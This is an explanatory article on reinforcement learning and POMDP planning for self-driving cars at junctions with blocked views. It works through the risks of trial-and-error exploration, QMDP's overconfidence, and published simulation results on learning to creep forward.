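# Partial observability and exploration risk in reinforcement learning for driving at junctions

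## Hidden traffic and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars at junctions without traffic lights, where streams of traffic cross or merge and each driver has to find a gap. These junctions are difficult because the car often cannot see the traffic it must avoid, a condition known as partial observability, and because a program that learns by trial and error will sooner or later try something dangerous.

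Suppose a car is waiting on a side road to turn left onto a main road, in a country where people drive on the right. It has to cross the traffic coming from its left and then merge with the traffic coming from its right. A van parked close to the corner blocks the view to the left, and the short visible stretch of main road is empty. The hidden stretch may also be empty, or another car may be ten metres behind the van. Papers on the subject use the term "ego vehicle" for the car that the learning program controls.

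### What the sensors miss

The van causes an occlusion, which means it blocks the sensors' view of part of the road. Even without the van, the car would have gaps in what it knows, because its sensors have a limited range. At a junction, that range has to cover the distance other traffic can travel while the car makes its turn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) calculated the range needed at junctions on 25 mph roads. A car starting from rest takes about five seconds to enter the junction, so it needs to detect traffic at least 55 metres away, or 75 metres if some drivers go a little over the limit. They gave their simulated car 100 metres, which left a margin for detection and tracking. A van that cuts the view to 20 metres takes away most of that distance, whatever the sensors' range on an open road.

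Measurements are also noisy. Isele and colleagues allowed a fixed two metres of uncertainty in the position of every vehicle they detected, and let the uncertainty grow as they projected the vehicle's path forward, because its driver might brake or speed up. Better hardware can reduce the noise, but it does much less to reduce uncertainty about what other drivers intend. When an approaching car slows down, its driver may be about to turn into the side road or may only have lifted off the accelerator for a moment.

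*Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning under uncertainty, attributes partial observability to two sources. One is noise, which makes readings of the same situation vary. The other is limited sensing, where several different situations produce the same reading. Occlusion, limited range and hidden intentions are all forms of limited sensing. This is the more serious problem at junctions, because averaging more readings of a road that looks empty will never reveal a car hidden behind a van.

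### Learning to turn from rewards

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the learning problem as a loop between an agent and its environment. At the junction, the agent is the program driving the ego vehicle, and the environment is everything else. The state is a full description of the situation, covering the position and speed of every road user, including any behind the van, and what each driver is about to do. The agent picks an action, such as waiting, creeping forward or going, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A large negative reward for a collision would, on its own, make waiting for ever the best choice, so a designer might add a positive reward for completing the turn and a small negative one for each moment of delay.

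The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written $\pi$. To compare actions, many methods estimate a Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A common algorithm, Q-learning, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. If action $a$ in state $s$ led to reward $r$ and new state $s'$, then

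$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. A crash after "go" pulls the Q-value of "go" down, and the values of the states that led up to it follow over later corrections.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find out that its estimates were wrong. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the best one it knows. Designers often start with a large $\varepsilon$ and reduce it during training. One weakness, described in the textbook chapter *Learning to Act*, is that the method treats all actions other than the best one alike. If waiting at the junction currently looks best, the random choice falls on "go" as often as on "creep", even when the agent already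 estimates that "go" would be disastrous. With three actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the car pulls out blind about once in thirty decisions.

The proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, including dangerous actions such as pulling out in front of a lorry.

### When an empty road and a hidden car look the same

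So far the agent has known the current state, as in a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The effects of an action may be uncertain in an MDP, but the agent always knows the current state.

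A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that last assumption. It adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never sees $s'$. For the waiting car, the observation "the visible road is empty" is very likely, and equally so, whether or not another car is behind the van.

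An agent can still reason about what it cannot see by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to every state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts where things have moved. A car that may have been behind the van a second ago has probably come closer, and a new one may have arrived behind the van. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then weights each predicted state by how well it fits the new observation, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to one. Seeing no car is also evidence. If a car travelling behind the van at normal speed would have emerged by now but none has, the probability of that car falls, though a slower or later one remains possible.

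Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so an agent that has it gains nothing by also storing its old observations. Computing the belief requires $T$ and $O$. Their paper assumes that both are complete and correct, but a learning agent usually lacks such a model at the start. Some safety methods require less because they track only the set of states that remain possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that even with the full model, finding the best policy for a POMDP is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

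The cheap alternative is to ignore the problem and run Q-learning on the raw observations as if they were states. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what the algorithm then learns. If the agent explores according to a fixed policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, the estimates settle at

$$Q(o,a)=\sum_{s}P^{\pi}(s\mid o,a)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}P(o'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\right]$$

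The important term is $P^{\pi}(s\mid o,a)$, which is how often the true state was $s$ when the agent saw $o$ and did $a$. The learned value of "go" on an empty-looking road therefore averages over the times the road was empty and the times a car was coming. If hidden cars were rare in training, the average can favour going, and the agent will go every time, even when a car is coming. If they were common, the agent may wait at the line indefinitely.

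The weights in that average also depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning. An agent that usually waits will see the empty-looking view at many different moments, whereas one that usually goes at the first chance will see it mainly just after a visible car has cleared, when the next car may be further back. In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues show that this no longer holds when part of the state is hidden. Their convergence result also requires a fixed exploration policy, but an epsilon-greedy agent changes its behaviour as its estimates change. A survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning* warns that Q-learning on observations can oscillate in simple environments.

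Singh and colleagues show how much this confusion can reduce reward, using an example with two states that look identical and two actions. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other. An agent that could see the state would earn $R$ at every step. An agent that always answers the same observation with the same action at best earns $R$ once, then loses $R$ at every step after that. The gap between the two agents' total discounted rewards is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $R$ grows. Choosing between the actions by coin toss does better in this example, with an average reward of zero. At a junction, though, a coin toss would still sometimes send the car out in front of hidden traffic.

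Memory helps with part of this. If the sensors detected a car before it passed behind the van, an agent that remembers the last few seconds can tell the situation apart from an empty road. A full history keeps growing, so practical agents compress it, for instance into a sliding window of recent observations or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) studies the information lost in this compression, and uses the term aliasing when one summary corresponds to two different beliefs. The paper proves that, for value estimates of a simple linear form, giving the simulator's true state to the value-estimating part of the learner during training removes the error terms that aliasing causes. The policy still acts on observations, however, and memory cannot help with a car that the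 sensors have never detected.

### Two meanings of exploration

To check for that car, a human driver has to creep forward until the hidden road comes into view. In a POMDP this is an information-gathering action, sometimes called exploration. The same word also covers the random actions of epsilon-greedy training. The two are easy to confuse at a junction because both can involve moving the car forward when the outcome is uncertain.

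Creeping forward reduces uncertainty about the present state, such as whether there is a car behind a van. Trial-and-error exploration reduces uncertainty about how the world works, such as what tends to happen when the ego vehicle pulls out at a given speed into a given gap. Murphy treats state uncertainty and model uncertainty under separate headings for this reason. An agent with a perfect model of traffic but a blocked view would have good reason to creep and no need to experiment. If it had a perfect view but no model, it would need to experiment instead.

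Creeping can make driving safer because the car commits to the turn only after it has seen the road, but a car that creeps too far sticks out into the lane. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does both. Their example is a robot that moves forward, crashes, and so learns that it is in a dead end. A planner with a good model can weigh such a risk beforehand, but an agent without one has to learn by trial and error, as it learns everything else, that creeping is useful and how far is too far.

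Trial and error carries a danger that tuning $\varepsilon$ cannot remove. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. They conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid such states completely without knowledge from outside its own experience. Occlusion makes this worse. An agent that pulls out past the van and finds the road clear receives a reward, which raises its estimate for "go". When hidden cars are rare, it may collect many such rewards before the first collision corrects the estimate, which is an average over every situation that looks like an empty road.

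### Changing the objective or restricting the actions

Safe reinforcement learning tries to deal with this. García and Fernández divided its methods into those that change what the agent is trying to maximise and those that keep the same objective but change how the agent explores. Many later papers use this division.

The worst-case criterion is the most cautious of the changed objectives. It ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. Taken literally, it would stop the ego vehicle from ever passing the van, because there could always be a fast car behind the van. García and Fernández report a test on a simulated cliff edge in which this pessimism did more harm than good. Risk-sensitive criteria subtract a penalty from the expected return, $\mathbb{E}(R)-\beta\omega$, where $R$ now stands for the total discounted reward, $\omega$ measures risk and $\beta$ sets the weight given to risk.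 Variance is a popular measure of risk, but a policy that leads to disaster every time can have a low variance. The probability of ending in an error state is closer to what a driver cares about, but the agent has to reach error states repeatedly to estimate it. Constrained criteria maximise the expected return subject to a limit on some other quantity, such as the expected number of collisions.

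Methods that change exploration mostly use outside knowledge. A designer can give the agent sensible initial estimates or recordings of good driving, which avoids the worst of the early random behaviour, though later exploration can still reach situations the recordings don't cover. A teacher, human or automatic, can step in during training when an action looks dangerous. García and Fernández caution that most such schemes assess danger from the current state, when it may already be too late to react, as when a car emerges from behind a van. A stricter approach is an action filter, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A shield is an action filter that is computed from a model and has a formal guarantee.

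The boundary between the groups is not sharp. García and Fernández admit that constrained methods could go in either group, since they leave the return being maximised unchanged, and Carr and colleagues prefer three groups: changed rewards, added costs and blocked actions. The two-way division remains in use, for instance in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which puts constrained methods in one group and shields in the other. For driving, Isele and colleagues favour restricting the actions. They argue that changing the objective may suit a robot that can tolerate a few failures, but that a single failure is often unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

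García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that are safe only after training. They observe that most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during training. Carr and colleagues define safe learning more strictly. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n$, and the agent drives with each of them in turn. Their definition requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy the safety constraint, and only the last to maximise reward as well.

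A guarantee that covers only the final policy $\pi_n$ does not limit what the earlier policies $\pi_1$ to $\pi_{n-1}$ do during training. Two training runs could end with the same flawless policy, one after no collisions and the other after ten thousand. In a simulator those collisions only use computing time, but on a public road they could injure or kill people. Safe training does not guarantee a safe final policy either. An instructor who brakes before every collision keeps the road safe, but unless the agent receives a penalty each time the instructor steps in, it may learn that pulling out past the van usually ends well.

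Neither promise guarantees safety around hidden traffic. The survey by García and Fernández covers learning in MDPs, where the agent sees the whole state. An action filter built on that assumption checks only the cars it has detected, so it can find the way clear and permit "go" at every step, during training and afterwards, without accounting for the car behind the van.

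## A blind T-junction worked through in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe a real junction. The ego vehicle is waiting at the end of the side road, and the van blocks its view to the left. With probability 0.2, another car is behind the van, close enough to hit the ego vehicle if it pulls out now. Crossing safely gives a reward of 1, and a crash gives a reward of −10.

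Waiting for a moment incurs a penalty of 0.01 and reveals nothing, while creeping forward incurs a penalty of 0.05 but lets the ego vehicle see the road. If the road is empty, the ego vehicle crosses and receives a reward of 1. If a car comes into view, the ego vehicle lets it pass and then crosses, which is worth 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for the delay.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that creeping carries no risk of its own and that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. We also assume that the chance of a hidden car stays at 0.2 however long the ego vehicle waits, because new cars arrive behind the van about as often as old ones leave.

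### The value of looking first

Crossing blind succeeds four times in five and ends in a crash the fifth time:

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-10)=-1.2$$

Creeping costs 0.05 whatever is behind the van, and the ego vehicle then acts on what it sees:

$$-0.05+0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.9=0.93$$

Waiting first only adds to the bill, since the ego vehicle must still creep afterwards.

| Plan | Value if the road is empty | Value if a car is hidden | Value at a 20% chance |
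| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross now | 1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Creep, then decide | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Wait once, creep, then decide | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Creeping is the best choice at 20%, but not at every probability. If the chance of a hidden car is $p$, crossing blind is worth $1-11p$ and creeping is worth $0.95-0.1p$. Crossing blind is better only when

$$1-11p>0.95-0.1p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p<\frac{0.05}{10.9}\approx 0.0046$$

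Skipping the look therefore makes sense only if the chance of a hidden car is below about 0.46%, or one in 218. The threshold is this low because looking reduces the return far less than crashing does. A crash penalty of 10 is mild, since it is only ten times the value of a single safe crossing. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

### Why the QMDP approximation keeps waiting

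These sums were easy because the example has two hidden states and ends after a few decisions. For larger problems, planners often use a shortcut called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as if the agent could always see the full state. It then averages the resulting Q-values, using the belief $b$ as the weights:

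$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a)=\sum_{s}b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

QMDP's average accounts for uncertainty about the present state, but each $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ is the value for an agent that will know exactly where everything is from the next step onwards, whatever action it takes now.

At the junction, this makes waiting look better than it is. If the road is empty, waiting costs 0.01 and the ego vehicle, now supposedly able to see that the road is empty, crosses for 1, which gives 0.99. If a car is there, waiting for it to pass is the right thing to do, and the value is the 0.9 from before, with the delay already included. Creeping gives 0.95 or 0.85, as in the table. The averages are

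$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(\text{wait})=0.8\times 0.99+0.2\times 0.90=0.972$$

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(\text{creep})=0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.85=0.93$$

Crossing blind is still worth −1.2. QMDP values creeping correctly, because creeping reveals the road. It overvalues waiting, whose true value is at most 0.92, because it assumes that waiting would reveal the road too, at a fifth of the penalty. The ego vehicle therefore waits. It learns nothing, so its belief stays at 0.2 and the same calculation makes it wait again. After a hundred waits, the penalties total 1, which equals the reward for a safe crossing.

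Hauskrecht proves in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* that QMDP assigns any belief at least its true value, since an agent cannot do better with less information. Hubmann (2019), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, calls a planner that relies on QMDP overconfident and unsafe. In this example the overconfidence only leaves the car stuck, but on the approach to a junction it could cause a crash. A car that keeps its speed because it expects to know everything a moment later may still be unable to see when it reaches the last point where it can brake in time.

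QMDP can sometimes creep. Hauskrecht notes that a QMDP controller may sometimes choose an action that gathers information. If the penalty for each wait were 0.07 and the other numbers stayed the same, QMDP would value waiting at 0.924 and would creep, because creeping would then carry a smaller penalty than waiting. Its value for creeping would still include nothing for the better view. This is why QMDP can work when following the route brings the hidden road into view, as Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) argue for their driving system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*.

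A planner can also get stuck at the line by assuming that the view will never clear, the opposite of QMDP's assumption that it will clear without any effort. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) tests such a planner in a driving simulator, at a T-junction where parked trucks hide part of the oncoming traffic. The planner works out every place a hidden car could reach over the next few seconds. Because it does not allow for later measurements that might rule some of those places out, the danger area grows until it covers the junction, and the ego vehicle always stops before entering. To avoid both errors, a planner has to predict what its sensors will detect after each possible action.

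### Counting the crashes in training

An agent that starts without the probability of a hidden car, or the cost of hitting one, has to estimate the values from experience. Suppose that early in training it has come to prefer waiting, and that it explores with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which makes it pull out blind in $0.1/3$ of its decisions, or about 3.3%. If it makes up to ten blind decisions on each approach, the probability that it pulls out at some point is

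$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{0.1}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 0.2875$$

A car is behind the van in a fifth of those cases, so the agent crashes on about 5.75% of approaches, or about 14,000 times in 250,000 approaches. This estimate doesn't account for the occasions when the agent randomly creeps forward and sees the road before pulling out. Including them lowers the rate to about 5%, or some 12,500 crashes.

The agent still crashes after it finds the right policy, as long as it keeps exploring. Once it prefers creeping, it usually makes only one blind decision per approach, but it still picks "cross" at random in 3.3% of those decisions. It now crashes on about 0.7% of approaches, or another 1,700 crashes in 250,000 approaches.

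Many training runs begin with an even larger share of random actions. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) compares its planner with a policy that picks its acceleration at random at a simulated T-junction. The random policy crashed in 9.8% of right turns and 75.7% of left turns, although nothing blocked the view and the sensors were only slightly noisy.

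### When rare danger looks safe

Lowering the chance of a hidden car reduces the number of crashes but makes the danger harder to learn. At a 1% chance, crossing blind is truly worth $1-0.11=0.89$, and creeping is worth 0.949, so the agent should still creep. The probability that 100 blind crossings in a row pass without a crash is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

In 37% of training runs, the agent earns a reward of 1 on every one of its first 100 blind crossings. Its average reward for crossing blind is then 1, which is higher than the reward for creeping, and it has no evidence from its own experience that creeping is better.

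More experience corrects the agent only slowly. After 300 blind crossings, there is about a 20% chance that it has had at most one crash, which leaves its average above 0.949. Two crashes would bring the average below that.

An agent that uses the Q-learning rule from the previous section may also forget a crash. With a correction size $\alpha$ of 0.1, a crash pulls an estimate of 1 down to −0.1. Each safe crossing then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and after 30 of them the estimate is again above the value of creeping. If each crossing has a 1% chance of a hidden car, the probability of 30 safe crossings in a row is 74%. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the effect of the crash last longer, but it also makes the agent slower to learn from the crash.

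### What a clean test shows

The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished policy. Suppose the policy has a crash rate of $p$ and completes $n$ independent runs without a crash. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest crash rate at which a clean record would still turn up at least one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

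If an agent completes $n$ runs without a crash, its crash rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs rule out rates above 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%. The agent would need about 650 blind crossings in a row without a crash to show that the chance of a hidden car is below 0.46%, the threshold below which crossing blind is worthwhile.

Bouton and colleagues compared their planner with a simple rule based on time to collision, which is how long an approaching car would take to reach the ego vehicle's path at its current speed. Under the rule, the ego vehicle pulls out when that time exceeds 4.5 seconds, a threshold they chose because it gave no collisions in a thousand simulations. In left turns, the planner crashed in two of a thousand runs, and the rule in none.

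The thousand clean runs only put the rule's crash rate below about 0.3%, so the difference is less decisive than it looks. A policy that crashed in 0.2% of runs would still have a 14% chance of completing a thousand without a crash. Choosing a threshold because its runs were clean also favours thresholds that got lucky, so the bound is valid only for new runs made after the choice.

The bound holds only for conditions like those tested, so a thousand runs with no van at the corner give no bound for a junction that has one.

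### Planners that work from a known model

We could calculate the values in the worked example with a few lines of arithmetic, without crashing a car, because the probabilities and rewards were given. POMDP planners take the same approach to realistic junctions. They simulate possible futures in a model and choose the action with the best expected result, so any crashes during planning occur only in simulation.

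Brechtel, Gindele and Dillmann (2014), in *Probabilistic decision-making under uncertainty for autonomous driving using continuous POMDPs*, applied this to driving decisions in which other road users' plans are uncertain. Brechtel (2015), in *Dynamic Decision-making in Continuous Partially Observable Domains*, describes one of their cases more fully. A car has to merge between two others that have priority, while a truck hides part of the road. Under the computed policy, the car first stops where it can see through the gap between the truck and a building. After 10.5 seconds it begins to accelerate, although it cannot see the first of the two cars then. The space it needs must be free, because a car there would have been visible earlier. The choice of viewing position and the inference that the space is free both follow from the model and the rewards, without anyone programming them.

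In a thousand simulations, the policy mostly merged into gaps longer than about 25 metres and waited when they were shorter. A few collisions still occurred, which Brechtel attributes to the uncertain behaviour of the other drivers.

Brechtel also measured how much computation time occlusion adds. At a crossing where a building and parked cars hid the traffic from the right, computing the policy took about five minutes. With a clear view of the same crossing, it took under ten seconds. The policy for the clear view never included a full stop, so using it at the blocked crossing would be dangerous.

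Bouton and colleagues instead planned while driving. The hidden part of the state was whether each approaching driver was holding a steady speed or changing it, and the planner did not deal with occlusion. Every quarter of a second, it updated its belief about each driver, simulated 2,000 possible futures and picked the best acceleration. It made left turns in 10.4 seconds on average, against 10.8 for the time-to-collision rule, but with the 0.2% of crashes mentioned above. They had deliberately given the planner a simpler model of traffic than the simulator used. Its predictions were off by 2.15 metres on average after 2.5 seconds, and they suggest this mismatch as one explanation for the crashes.

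Hubmann's planner accounts for hidden traffic while driving. It places a phantom vehicle at the edge of the visible part of each lane. The phantom has unlimited length and a speed 30% above the limit, so it represents any number of cars that might be there. For every future position of the ego vehicle, the planner calculates how much of the road the sensors would see. The more hidden road a move uncovers, the higher the chance that a car appears in the simulation.

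At a junction where the corner of a house blocks the view, Hubmann compared his planner with one that considers only the current view and one that knows where every hidden car is. He tested one case with no hidden car and seven with a hidden car at different starting positions, running each of those seven 50 times. Averaged over all eight cases, crossing took 14.2 seconds with the current view only, 12.1 with Hubmann's planner and 11.5 with full knowledge. Hubmann's planner gained most of its advantage by not braking for a blocked view that was about to open up. The advantage was much smaller when a moving car blocked the view and soon drove off.

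In another test, the ego vehicle could turn left safely only after shifting sideways in its lane to see past an obstacle. It never turned when limited to forward motion, but did when it could also move sideways. However, part of the incentive to look came from a reward for widening the view, which Hubmann had added because the combined problem was so hard to solve in the time available.

To avoid trial and error, these planners need a model made up of a map of the junction, a description of how other drivers move and react, the error rates of the sensors, and a set of rewards. To handle occlusion, the model must also include how likely hidden traffic is and how fast it may be going. Hubmann assumed about one vehicle per 100 metres of hidden road. A wrong figure can make the planner cross blind. In the worked example, a planner given a 0.3% chance of a hidden car would skip the look, since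 0.3% is below the threshold. If the true figure were 2%, it would crash on one approach in fifty, and it would keep doing so because it does not learn from its crashes.

Hubmann gives two reasons why the planners also scale poorly. One is the number of possible beliefs. Each additional state adds a dimension to the space of beliefs, and each additional road user multiplies the number of states. Brechtel describes each vehicle with four numbers, which makes twelve for the ego vehicle and two others. Dividing each of the twelve into four ranges would give nearly 17 million states. His method needed only 442 because it merged situations that require the same decision, but he still advises reducing most scenes to the two other cars that matter most.

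The other reason is the number of possible histories. With three actions and only two possible observations at each step, ten steps can produce $6^{10}$ histories, or about 60 million, and exact planning has to consider all of them. Hauskrecht's test problem, a robot in a maze of 20 rooms, was already beyond the exact methods of its time.

Sampling planners avoid this by exploring only the more promising futures. Bey, Tratz and colleagues write in *Tutorial on Sampling-based POMDP-planning for Automated Driving* that these planners make it practical to solve problems that once had to be oversimplified. In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) use the same sampling method as Hubmann for junctions where the ego vehicle has to give way.

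Crowded junctions remain difficult. Bouton (2018), in *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, observes that most POMDP planners for driving handle only a few road users and rarely deal with both hidden intentions and occlusion. He solves a small problem for the ego vehicle and each pair of other road users or obstacles, then combines the values. This allows for many more road users, but the combined policy is no longer the best one for the whole scene.

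## A deep Q-network that learned to creep forward

POMDP planners need a model of the junction before they can choose an action, but an agent that learns by trial and error does not. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) tested whether such an agent would learn to creep forward on its own. The agent was free to try any action during training, and its reward included no bonus for seeing more of the road.

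### What the agent saw and could do

Basic Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impractical when cars can be anywhere on the road at any speed. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the stored estimates with a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

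$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

The quantity in brackets is the same gap that Q-learning closes a little at each step. Because all situations share the same parameters, a crash in one also changes the estimates for similar ones.

The network's input was a bird's-eye view of the junction, divided into a grid. Each cell that contained a car held the car's heading and speed. For the tests with occlusion, Isele and colleagues traced lines of sight from the ego vehicle past the obstacles, marked every cell that the lines could not reach, and left out any cars in those cells. The marker distinguished hidden cells from visibly empty ones.

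The agent followed a fixed path through the junction, using one of three sets of actions. With Time-to-Go, the agent chooses only between waiting and going, and cannot stop once it has gone. With Sequential, it accelerates, brakes or holds its speed throughout the crossing. Creep-and-Go adds the option of moving forward slowly, but the agent still cannot stop after choosing to go. Each simulation step lasted 0.2 seconds. A single "wait" in Time-to-Go could last one, two, four or eight steps, so the agent did not have to learn a long wait one step at a time.

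The reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. For the tasks without occlusion, Time-to-Go trained on 250,000 simulated crossings of each junction. Sequential learned more slowly, needing a million crossings and each car's time to collision as an extra input to come close to Time-to-Go's performance.

### Results with a clear view

The first tests used five tasks in a traffic simulator, with every car visible. Four were a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes and a straight crossing. The fifth and hardest was a six-lane crossing in heavier traffic. Each method had 10,000 test runs per task and 20 seconds to finish each run.

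The baseline was a rule based on time to collision (TTC), like the one Honda was then using on its test car. For each task, Isele and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that gave no collisions. In 10,000 runs on each of the four easier tasks, Time-to-Go crashed four times in right turns and once in each of the other three. In those three tasks, the difference between one crash and the rule's zero could easily be chance.

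Averaged over all five tasks, Time-to-Go crossed 28% faster than the rule, and Sequential 19% faster. The difference was largest at the six-lane crossing, where the rule got across in time in only 39.2% of runs, not far above the 29.9% for random actions. Time-to-Go succeeded in 98.5% of runs there but crashed in 0.84%.

Under the rule, the ego vehicle waited until every lane was clear. The network had learned to set off while cars were still passing through the far lanes, because they would be gone by the time the ego vehicle got there. It had also learned to estimate whether an approaching driver had time to brake. The simulated drivers braked for the ego vehicle in these tests, so the low crash rate depended partly on their braking.

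### Results behind obstacles

In the occlusion tests, the ego vehicle had to turn left across two lanes while obstacles 30, 60 or 90 metres long blocked its view to the left, the right or both. Isele and colleagues doubled the traffic density and raised the time limit to 60 seconds, or 300 steps. They also stopped the other cars from slowing down, so that a car the agent had not detected was more likely to hit it. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, followed by the percentage that ran out of time.

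| Method | 30 m obstacles | 60 m obstacles | 90 m obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTC rule with creeping | 0 / 15.9 | 0 / 16.9 | 0 / 12.4 |
| Time-to-Go | 29.2 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 6.2 | 27.9 / 45.8 |
| Sequential | 7.3 / 0.1 | 11.1 / 0.1 | 13.8 / 0 |
| Creep-and-Go | 7.1 / 0.1 | 7.1 / 0 | 3.7 / 0 |

Time-to-Go, the best method with a clear view, was now the worst. It could not edge forward for a better view, so it had to pull out blind or wait. Creep-and-Go and Sequential both learned to edge forward on their own. Sequential reached the point of full visibility sooner and crossed in about 10 seconds, compared with 12 to 16 for Creep-and-Go. But Creep-and-Go had a higher success rate, which Isele and colleagues attribute to its small set of actions making creeping easier to learn.

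The rule with hand-programmed creeping never crashed, but it took about 29 seconds when it succeeded and ran out of time in roughly one run in seven.

These crash rates are hundreds of times higher than those with a clear view, but occlusion is only one of the reasons. Traffic was also twice as dense, and the other drivers never braked. On a real road, some of those who hit the ego vehicle would have stopped in time. The comparison between action sets is more reliable because all of them were tested under the same conditions. With 60-metre obstacles, being able to creep cut the crash rate from about 37% to 7%.

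### Whether the reward favours crossing blind

The rewards match those in the worked example of the blind T-junction, where crossing blind was a poor choice because the agent could look first. An agent that cannot creep does not have that option. Below, we calculate when such an agent gains by crossing blind. This calculation is not from the paper, and it leaves out discounting and the small step penalties during the crossing.

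An agent that cannot creep and waits out all 300 steps ends with a return of −3. Crossing blind with a crash probability of $p$ is again worth $1-11p$, so it is better when

$$1-11p>-3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p<\frac{4}{11}\approx 36\%$$

The reward therefore favours a blind crossing even when more than one in three ends in a crash. Comparing this with Time-to-Go's results requires excluding the runs that timed out, because the agent never pulled out in them. Of the crossings the agent attempted, 29% ended in a crash with 30-metre obstacles, 39% with 60-metre ones and 51% with 90-metre ones.

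Only the first figure is below the threshold. With the longer obstacles, the agent would have earned more reward by never moving, so the reward alone cannot explain those crashes. Discounting makes them harder to explain because it reduces the penalty for a long wait. Isele and colleagues do not give their discount factor, but at 0.99 the total penalty for 300 steps would be only 0.95, and the threshold would drop to 18%. The threshold also falls as time runs out, reaching 23% with 150 steps left, even without discounting. The grid does not include the time, so the network had no information about how many steps remained, and its estimates may have been poor.

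The same arithmetic can compare Creep-and-Go with the rule that never crashed. With 60-metre obstacles, Creep-and-Go succeeded in 92.9% of runs and crashed in 7.1%, and its successful runs took 80 steps on average. If its crashed runs lasted about as long, its average return was

$$0.929-0.071\times 10-0.80\approx -0.58$$

The rule succeeded in 83.1% of runs, taking about 144.5 steps, and timed out in the other 16.9%:

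$$0.831\times(1-1.445)-0.169\times 3\approx -0.88$$

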